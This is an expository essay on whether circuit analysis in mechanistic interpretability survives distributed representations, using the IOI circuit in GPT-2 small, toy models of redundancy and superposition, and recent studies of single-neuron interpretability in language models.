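# Whether circuit-level mechanistic interpretability applies to neural networks with distributed features

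## Circuits, features and the argument from distribution

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of it is circuit analysis, in which a researcher picks one behaviour of a network, looks for a small set of internal parts that produces it, and describes what each part does. The method has had successes, but a standing objection is that networks often spread one piece of information over many parts and use one part for many purposes. If this is the normal case, a small set of parts with clear functions may not exist, or several different sets may explain the same behaviour equally well. How serious the objection is depends largely on what "spread" means and what counts as a part.

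### Transformers and their components

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but they don't write the algorithm that the network ends up using. Training produces it by adjusting the weights until the network's outputs fit the data.

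Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and tens of thousands long in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since no processing happens in it. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so that at the end of the network:

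final residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The embedding is the list of numbers that initially represents the token. Because the rest is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one term and let the later layers recompute.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a query, compares it with keys from that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights. It then copies a transformed version of what the heavily weighted positions hold. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

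A component is a part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a neuron, a head, a whole layer or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons). A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate result, that the network represents and uses, such as "this name has occurred before". There is no agreed formal definition of a feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, reserve the word for units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, instead require a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. The causal requirement matters because activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output.

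A circuit is a set of components, with their connections, that someone proposes as the mechanism of one behaviour.

### Where the idea came from

Circuit analysis began with image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and found that the weights often revealed an understandable algorithm. A neuron that detects curves, for example, receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. When the researchers set such weights by hand, the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. The paper makes three claims, which it calls speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions in activation space, the second is that weights connect features into circuits,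 and the third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Many of the circuits it studied had fewer than a dozen features.

The same essay describes the main difficulty in tracing circuits. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have nothing obvious in common. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Elsewhere in the network, a single neuron detects cars from windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this arrangement superposition and suggested that it lets a network hold more features than it has neurons. It also makes circuits harder to trace, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections.

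Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers, starting with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs. They could explain much of these models' behaviour by tracing paths between attention heads. They reported far less success with MLP layers and called this a major weakness of their work.

### Ablation and substitution

How does one test whether a set of components matters? The usual test case is indirect-object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Write *f*(*x*) for the network's output on this prompt *x*, and let *S* be a set of components. Then

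*f*(*x* | *S* ← *a*)

is the output on the same prompt when the activations of *S* take the values *a* and the rest of the network recomputes as usual. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use an equivalent notation from causal inference and measure the importance of a component by the change in some score of the output, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

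In an ablation, *a* is a value that removes the component's contribution: zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a random input. These are not interchangeable. Zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the component's average output as a constant. The information an average preserves depends on the sentences used to compute it. If every sentence contains a repeated name, the average will still carry the fact that some name occurs twice.

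In a substitution, *a* comes from a specific source, most commonly the activation of *S* on a chosen second input. This version is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Suppose the second prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", so the right answer is "John". If the network, still running on the first prompt, now gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary", then *S* carried the information that decides between the names. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines circuit size as the number of components in the smallest set whose substitution makes the output follow the second prompt more often than a stated threshold.

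### The circuit for indirect-object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Across 100,000 prompts, the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple procedure would solve the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

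The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and signal its position |
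| Induction heads | 4 | Give the same signal by another route, using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name mainly when the name movers are out of action |

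The evidence for these roles is uneven. It is strong for the three name movers. Given a name, each puts it among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues also examined the S-inhibition heads closely and found that they carry two signals, one for which name occurs twice and one for where it first occurred. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences that kept or reversed each signal, or randomized the name signal, and found that the logit difference was close to 2.31*P* + 0.99*T*. *P* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and *T* is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. The position signal therefore affects the logit difference more than the name signal does. The researchers say they left out several checks on the duplicate token and induction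 heads for lack of time.

With every head outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference stayed at 87% of its full value. This is a good result, although the circuit failed the hardest of the tests its discoverers set for it. The result also covers only attention heads, since all the MLP layers remained in place. Of the MLP layers, only the first did much harm when ablated alone, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the IOI task.

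IOI has since become the field's reference case. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding circuits, calls IOI the most-replicated task in the literature and uses the 2022 list of heads to check whether new search methods find the right components.

### The argument from distribution

The objection to circuit analysis can now take a more exact form.

1. A circuit explanation of a behaviour needs a small set of components with roles that someone can describe.
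2. Trained networks spread their features over many components.
3. What is spread over many components has no small carrier, that is, no small set of components that does the work.
4. So circuit explanations do not apply to trained networks.

Premise 1 follows from the aim of circuit analysis, which is to understand the network. A circuit that included half the network would hardly be easier to understand than the whole, and a reader would learn only where to look from a list of heads without roles. But "small" has no fixed meaning. The IOI circuit contains 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, or 1.1% counting each head separately at each token position, as Wang and colleagues do. Three heads are enough for the same task in the same model by the substitution test of He and colleagues, who applied it only at the last word of the prompt.

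Premise 2 has considerable support. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, since single neurons and single heads both respond to unrelated things and some representations seem to span several layers. A calculation by Elhage and colleagues also supports the premise. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons have to communicate through it.

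The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is less obvious than it sounds. It infers which components a behaviour depends on from how a network represents features. It also assumes that "component" means the same thing throughout, whereas much of the evidence for premise 2 concerns neurons and the best-known circuit consists of attention heads. A weaker version is easier to defend. Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, which they attribute partly to distributed representations and to redundancy, where more than one pathway can produce the behaviour. They report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

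The IOI circuit shows that one real language model has a fairly small set of heads with describable roles. This may not refute the argument outright, because a defender can answer that a head is a large component with room for many features, and that the distributed part of the computation may take place in the MLP layers, which the analysis left untouched.

Three replies are open to someone who wants to keep circuit analysis.

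One is to deny premise 2, or at least deny that it holds generally. Olah and colleagues knew about polysemantic neurons but still judged, after thousands of hours of study, that the typical neuron is understandable. More recently, according to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire has argued in an essay that many individual MLP neurons in language models are already interpretable, which would mean that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

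One can also accept that features are spread over neurons but deny premise 3 by choosing units other than neurons. Suppose a network marks a text as French by slightly raising the activation of 1,000 neurons, so that no ten of them carry much of the signal. The whole pattern is a single direction, so if the units are directions, one unit carries the whole signal, and a researcher can remove or replace it in one step. The right directions are hard to find because, unlike neurons, they are not marked in the network's layout. As Mueller and colleagues point out, finding them takes an extra tool, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. This raises the question of whether units found this way belong to the network or to the tool.

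The third reply is that the conclusion holds only for some behaviours. He et al. examined ten training runs of one small language model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their random seed. On IOI, where all ten were at least 91% accurate, the smallest sufficient sets that they found ranged from one to five heads. For induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence, their search found no sufficient set smaller than twelve heads in any run. If results like these hold up, the argument is correct only for some combinations of network and task. Even a behaviour with no small circuit could still be explained in other ways. Barez et al. recall that in the 1990s researchers described recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, as finite-state automata, by grouping the network's internal activity into a handful of states and recording which input led from one state to the next.

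## Five ways in which a computation can be arranged

According to premise 3 of the argument from distribution, a feature spread over many parts never has a small carrier. Whether that is true depends on how the parts work together. A network may rely on a single part, keep a backup, need two parts at once, add up many small contributions, or store several features in the same parts. Researchers have called nearly all of these arrangements "distributed", but removing or replacing a part affects them differently, and some of them have a small carrier.

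### Distributed codes in the 1980s

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast local and distributed representations in networks of simple units. In a local representation, each unit stands for one entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. Their chapter is in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume collection edited by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), which also includes Paul Smolensky's chapter on the neural and conceptual interpretation of such models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, credit Smolensky with the idea of "patterns" that are linear combinations of units, which interpretability researchers now call directions.

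The case for distributed codes was mainly one of efficiency. Suppose a feature is a point in a space of *k* dimensions, such as position, orientation and size, and each of *n* units switches on for any point within a zone of radius *r*. As the point moves, the pattern of active units changes whenever it crosses the edge of a zone. Larger zones have more edges to cross, so

accuracy ∝ *n* · *r*^(*k*−1)

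In six dimensions, doubling the radius of each unit's zone makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit is less specific. The gain disappears if many features are present at once, because several then fall into each zone and the pattern no longer distinguishes one combination from another. Hinton and colleagues concluded that this scheme, which they call coarse coding, only works for sparse features, which are absent most of the time.

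Hinton and colleagues did not think that distributed codes ruled out localised functions. In one of their examples, a network stores the fact that chimpanzees like onions. One group of units represents whoever does the liking, and another represents what they like. "Chimpanzee" and "gorilla" are different patterns over the same group, which has a single role. Hinton and colleagues describe such representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A researcher would find a small carrier here only by treating whole groups, rather than single units, as components. The chapter also contains an early form of the objection to circuit analysis. If a network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences, even someone who has set every connection by hand may only seem to understand it.

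The word "distributed" has remained ambiguous. Olah (2023) separates two meanings, composition and superposition, in a note also called *Distributed Representations*. The note uses examples that Thorpe devised for neuroscience in 1989. With four colours and four shapes, a local code gives each of the 16 coloured shapes its own neuron. A compositional code has four neurons for colours and four for shapes, so a green square activates two of the eight neurons. A dense code numbers the 16 coloured shapes in binary and needs only four neurons, but a later neuron that takes a weighted sum of those four cannot, in general, pick out all the green shapes.

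The compositional code is distributed if the features are objects, since a green square is a pattern over two neurons, but local if the features are colours and shapes. Olah considers the compositional code very favourable for interpretability, because a person can study the eight neurons separately and then combine the results. The dense code is the most extreme form of superposition. Composition and superposition compete for the same space, because *m* binary neurons can store either *m* features that occur in every combination or exponentially many that never occur together.

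### The five arrangements in a toy network

Suppose a network records one binary feature, such as "this text is in French", in two parts, *a* and *b*. Both are 1 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off, and a later part computes the output from them. With a single carrier, the output is *a*, and *b* is an unused copy. With backup copies, the output is max(*a*, *b*), which is 1 if either part is 1. With a conjunction, it is min(*a*, *b*), which is 1 only if both are 1. With a sum of small contributions, ten parts hold the feature instead of two, and the output is their mean.

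Superposition needs more than one feature. Put three features into two neurons, along directions 120 degrees apart:

feature 1 = (0, 1)
feature 2 = (−0.87, −0.5)
feature 3 = (0.87, −0.5)

When only feature 2 is on, the first neuron's activation is −0.87 and the second's is −0.5. To read a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. For feature 2 this gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.

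The table gives the output after each of four interventions. An "on" run is one in which the feature is present. The last row is for feature 2.

| Arrangement | Output | Zero one part of an "on" run | Zero all parts of an "on" run | Copy "on" into one part of an "off" run | Copy "off" into one part of an "on" run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single carrier | *a* | 0 for *a*, 1 for *b* | 0 | 1 for *a*, 0 for *b* | 0 for *a*, 1 for *b* |
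| Backup copies | max(*a*, *b*) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conjunction | min(*a*, *b*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | mean of ten parts | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Superposition | reading of feature 2 | 0.25 for the first neuron, 0.75 for the second | 0 | 0.75 for the first, 0.25 for the second | 0.25 for the first, 0.75 for the second |

We can't tell the first four networks apart by their outputs if we leave them intact or zero every part. We can only distinguish them by intervening on some, but not all, of the parts.

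In the max network, zeroing one part of an "on" run doesn't change the output, but copying "on" into one part of an "off" run switches the output on. In the min network, zeroing one part switches the output off, but copying "on" into one part has no effect. A researcher who only zeroed parts one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither *a* nor *b* matters in the max network, and one who only copied "on" into one part at a time would wrongly conclude the same about the min network.

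*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls an interchange intervention noising when it copies from the "off" run into the "on" run, and denoising when it copies the other way. Noising tests whether a part is necessary to maintain a behaviour and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it, and neither result implies the other. The same holds for the connections between components. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which is about language models that undergo further training, repeats the point that noising finds every part of a conjunction but not every backup in a set, while denoising does the opposite.

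The columns for zeroing one part and for copying "off" into one part agree only because "off" is zero. If the parts held 1 for "off" and 2 for "on", zeroing one part of the min network would give 0, which it never outputs on an ordinary input. This toy example illustrates the problem that zero is an arbitrary value for an ablation.

The toy networks also show that circuit size can depend on the direction of the substitution. Switching the output from off to on takes one part in the max network and two in the min network. Switching it from on to off takes two parts with max and one with min. The ten-part mean takes six parts in either direction to get past one half. Premise 3 is false for backup copies, at least for switching the output on, because each copy of the feature is a small carrier. The difficulty there is that there are too many small carriers. The premise holds up better for the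 mean, where no small group of parts has much effect.

### Mixed arrangements in transformers

A real circuit can combine several arrangements, and the arrangement can change from one layer to the next. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The early part of the circuit is a conjunction because the neuron needs both inputs. If the researcher noises the components one at a time, the head, the neuron and both word embeddings all turn out to be necessary. If the researcher denoises them one at a time, only restoring the neuron restores the behaviour. The neuron is a single carrier, since its activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Restoring the head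 alone fails because the word in the place of "Peace" is still wrong.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these arrangements in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They call backups OR gates, conjunctions AND gates, and sums ADDER gates. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only noising detects it, to an OR gate if only denoising detects it, and to an ADDER gate if both do. They then removed either one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

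Removing one connection of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one connection of an OR gate had little effect, and for ADDER gates the second removal added considerably to the damage from the first. Some of this agreement comes from the sorting, since a connection whose removal does obvious damage would not have ended up among the OR gates. Comparing one removal with two is a better test because the sorting does not guarantee the result. The roles of the components also fit, since OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function in the known IOI circuit, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions.

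In the same experiments, ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other two kinds. It is unclear how common each kind is, because the counts depended on the search method. One method found nearly equal numbers of all three, and another found mostly ADDER connections. Some sums can also be misclassified as conjunctions if the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit.

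### Why overlapping directions can work

In superposition, unlike the other arrangements, intervening on one part affects several features unequally. Zeroing the first neuron leaves feature 1 intact, since its direction doesn't use that neuron. Features 2 and 3 both become (0, −0.5). Each feature's projection onto its own direction falls from 1 to 0.25, and its projection onto the other's direction is also 0.25, so a later part cannot recover which of the two was on. Zeroing the second neuron erases feature 1 but leaves features 2 and 3 at 0.75, with opposite signs in the first neuron that make them easy to distinguish. Features in the same layer can therefore differ in whether they are localised, since the second neuron carries all of feature 1 but only a small part of features 2 and 3.

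Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so three features have to overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is on, the readings of the others change too. Neural networks can suppress much of this interference with a nonlinear function. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Features that are on | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
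|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single feature comes through perfectly. Two together come through at half strength, and three cancel out, so the network cannot distinguish "all" from "none". How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each is on half the time, independently of the others, then 57% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is on 1% of the time, the figure is about 1%. Sparsity makes the overlap tolerable because the code then fails on few inputs. Hinton and colleagues had set the same condition for coarse coding.

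Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such codes. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values *x* into fewer dimensions and recover it:

*h* = *Wx*
*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction of one feature, and *b* is a list of constants, one for each feature. Each feature was zero with probability *S* and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Some features were weighted more heavily than others in the training score.

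With 20 features, five dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the five most important features, gave each its own dimension and dropped the rest. As sparsity increased, it began to store more features than it had dimensions, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. In other runs, five features in two dimensions formed a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each adds about 0.31 to the other's reading, and a ReLU alone would let this interference through. The networks learned slightly negative values of *b*, which cut the interference off, and lengthened the feature vectors to compensate. Without the ReLU, the same network never gained anything from superposition, however sparse the features were.

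Elhage and colleagues also calculated how much of a dimension each feature gets by dividing the squared length of the feature's direction by the sum of the squared overlaps of all features, including the feature itself, with that direction. In the triangle this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. They thought there was a good chance that the neat geometry was partly specific to their toy models. Whether large trained networks use superposition is a separate, empirical question.

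Later theory makes the decoder's role more explicit. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts features as in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated kind can recover each of them to within a stated error. Two very sparse features can share one dimension almost without loss if the decoder has a ReLU, but every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A linear decoder can recover every combination of active features only if the layer's width grows almost as fast as the square of the number of features active at once. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations can do so with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

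### "Distributed" relative to which components?

So far the components of the max network have been *a* and *b*. One can describe the same network with two other quantities, the average of the parts and half their difference:

*s* = (*a* + *b*)/2
*d* = (*a* − *b*)/2

Then max(*a*, *b*) = *s* + |*d*| and min(*a*, *b*) = *s* − |*d*|. On every ordinary input the copies agree, so *d* is zero and the output is *s*. Zeroing *s* in an "on" run switches either network off, and copying *s* from an "on" run into an "off" run switches either network on. The network that reads only *a* behaves the same way, because *a* = *s* + *d*. The ten-part network outputs the average by definition. A researcher who treats the average as one component will therefore find a single carrier in all four networks.

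This is a small example of the second reply to the argument from distribution. No small set of the ten parts carries their mean, but a small set of directions does. The drawback of switching from parts to directions is that someone who intervenes only on *s* cannot tell the four networks apart, and so will not learn what happens if *a* alone fails.

A rotation does not remove superposition, because the feature directions still overlap. If a researcher removes feature 2's direction while feature 1 is on, this overlap makes the reading of feature 1 drop from 1 to 0.75. A layer can instead have two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, such as (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but removing one feature's direction leaves the other feature unchanged. This layer has no superposition, since it has two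 dimensions for two features. Olah calls this a trivial sense of "distributed" because a rotation turns it into a local code. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by feature directions rather than neurons. Barez and colleagues also caution that polysemantic neurons alone do not show that a network uses superposition.

Elhage and colleagues think that whether some components are more natural than others depends on the layer. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons special and may encourage features to line up with them. They say such a layer has a privileged basis. A word embedding has no privileged basis, because one could multiply it by any invertible matrix, build the inverse into the weights that read it, and get a network with exactly the same behaviour but different coordinates. The number of coordinates that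 carry a feature in such a vector is therefore meaningful only relative to a chosen set of coordinates.

Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of interchange interventions on individual neurons. These interventions rest on the assumption that each neuron has its own causal role, so they will miss a variable that the network stores as a pattern over several neurons. Even the number of copies can depend on how the network is described. For example, Wu and colleagues point out that a network that computes *x* − *x* + *x* returns its input and can be regarded as copying it in two different ways.

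### Distributed codes with and without redundancy

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation, which is correct by the 1986 definition. Whether a code is distributed depends on how its features are spread across components. Redundancy is a different kind of property, which a computation has if two separate sets of components can each produce the behaviour without the other. For a given choice of components, a network can have either property, both or neither.

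The max network is redundant, but its code is local because each part carries only one feature. The three-feature code is distributed but not redundant, because if the first neuron is removed, no other component can separate feature 2 from feature 3. A network has both properties if it stores the three-feature code twice, in two separate pairs of neurons, and the later part uses the larger of the two readings. Either pair can then fail without changing the output. A network with a single part *a* has neither property.

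The ten-part mean is a borderline case because it tolerates damage without holding a second copy of anything. It still gives 0.6 after losing any four parts, which can look like redundancy to someone who removes a few and sees no change in behaviour. But no two separate groups among the ten could each push the output above one half, because each group would need six parts.

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) draws a similar distinction. In what it calls generic distributed coding, different groups of components may carry different pieces of a feature. In shared encoding, the same feature can be found in several non-overlapping groups that the researcher fixed in advance. Shared encoding is closer to redundancy but does not guarantee it, because a network need not use everything it encodes. In the single-carrier network, a classifier trained on *b* would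 recover the feature perfectly, even though changing *b* never affects the output. To show that *a* and *b* are backups, a researcher has to find that the behaviour continues when either part is removed and stops when both are.

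## Are features really spread over neurons?

Premise 2 of the argument from distribution is that trained networks spread their features over many components. Most of the evidence for it concerns the neurons in MLP layers, and until recently most interpretability researchers accepted the premise. In 2026 several groups studied neurons again with better tools and newer models, and reported that single neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed.

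The premise combines two claims, that a typical neuron has no role anyone can describe and that a typical behaviour depends on many neurons. Either could be true without the other, and these studies make it possible to separate them.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The case against treating each neuron as a single feature began with InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and a car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons in the next layer. Elhage and colleagues then used toy models to explain why training might produce such mixtures.

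Neurons in language models looked even less interpretable. Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published in October 2026. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used a language model to describe neurons automatically. About 1.7% of them were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

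Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list further reasons: the best description of a neuron can change with the texts used to produce it, representations appear to change from one layer to the next, and facts seem to be spread across many neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, gave less complete and less readable explanations than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

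Some of the older evidence was mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using classifiers that used only a few neurons as input. Early layers represented many features with combinations of neurons, but middle layers had neurons that each seemed dedicated to a single higher-level feature of the context.

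Polysemantic neurons need not be a sign of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that they can also arise because a network encodes features nonlinearly. Cammarata proposes another explanation.

### The dispute over InceptionV1

Cammarata worked with Olah on the original InceptionV1 circuits and now believes they misread both famous examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, he thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

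The other example matters more because Olah and colleagues introduced the idea of superposition to describe it. They assumed that the network stored the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. If he is right, the example lacks an essential part, because a network can only use features in superposition if something later in the network separates them again.

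Cammarata says the last layers of InceptionV1 were hard to understand because architectural problems made the later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools made the result look worse than it was. Developers have since changed how they build networks to help deep layers learn. He trained a version with these improvements, on the same data and at the same size, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer to be easily interpretable. In the original, he and his colleagues had found almost none that were.

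He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the small versions should have mixed unrelated features together instead. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises two further results from the essay. Layers that Cammarata limited to very few neurons also seemed to stay interpretable, and SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons.

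Cammarata calls his alternative explanation recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to new cases that resemble the ones it already covers, much as a branch grows smaller branches. For example, a neuron that first detected "iy" came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these cases would think the neuron detected two unrelated features.

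The retrained network is good evidence that an image classifier need not have tangled neurons. The evidence about the original network is weaker, because it depends partly on reinterpreting old examples, and people who look for a connection between two kinds of image will often find one. The V-shape explanation is easy to test with pictures of cats and cars in which the V is hidden. Recursive generalization is harder to refute, since a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost anything. The best support for it comes from Cammarata's later observations of how neurons grow during training. He says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons of a network with the old architecture.

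### Single neurons in current language models

An MLP layer in a current language model first computes an activation *h* for each of its neurons. A matrix called the down-projection then turns these activations into the layer's output:

output = *h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*w*ₙ

Each *w* is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as the residual stream, so a neuron always writes along the same direction and the input changes only the amount and the sign. Positive and negative activations push the output in opposite directions, so Cammarata treats them as two "poles" of the neuron and describes each separately.

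In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The 90% figure is not comparable to the 2023 figure of 1.7% interpretable neurons, because the models, tools and scoring are all different. Cammarata says his figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

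In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, report more systematic measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. They reasoned that neurons could fail as units of analysis if they had no identifiable role of their own, if they responded strongly to too wide a range of inputs, or if no description was precise enough to predict their behavior.

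The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token to zero. The model's loss, which measures how poor its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from the top and bottom 3% of its range.

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron's main mode is for Colorado, and it has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found that neurons with more than one important mode had only a few.

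AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict from the description whether the neuron fires in a passage, compared with random text | 95% correct |
| Ablate the neuron, then put back the activations that the description predicts, where the neuron fires strongly | Repairs 73% of the damage that can be repaired |
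| Write a text that makes the neuron fire | Stronger activations than anywhere in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The 95% figure is the least impressive of these, because random text seldom has anything to do with the neuron. The description "Colorado" would do well on this test even if the neuron responded only to Denver. The second test is more demanding, because the rest of the network runs on the predicted activations, and a vague description would predict the wrong ones. It covers only strong activations, but the model depends on those most.

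*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), tests whether the sparsity result holds for other models. It covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In all four families of dense models, which have no router and run every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed went up.

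| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The original result also looks less striking when all the active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (about 8%) in the selected experts, but they left untouched another expert that is always on. According to inneratom-ai's calculation, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when that expert is included. A rule that ranks all the active neurons together can stay within the same loss while keeping 12%.

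These counts are much larger than any circuit a person could study, but they cover everything a model needs to predict ordinary text, from grammar to factual knowledge, rather than a single circuit. The method also keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, which may not be the ones that affect the output most, so a better ranking might lower the counts. Finding out how many neurons one behaviour needs requires testing that behaviour separately.

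### How many neurons one behaviour needs

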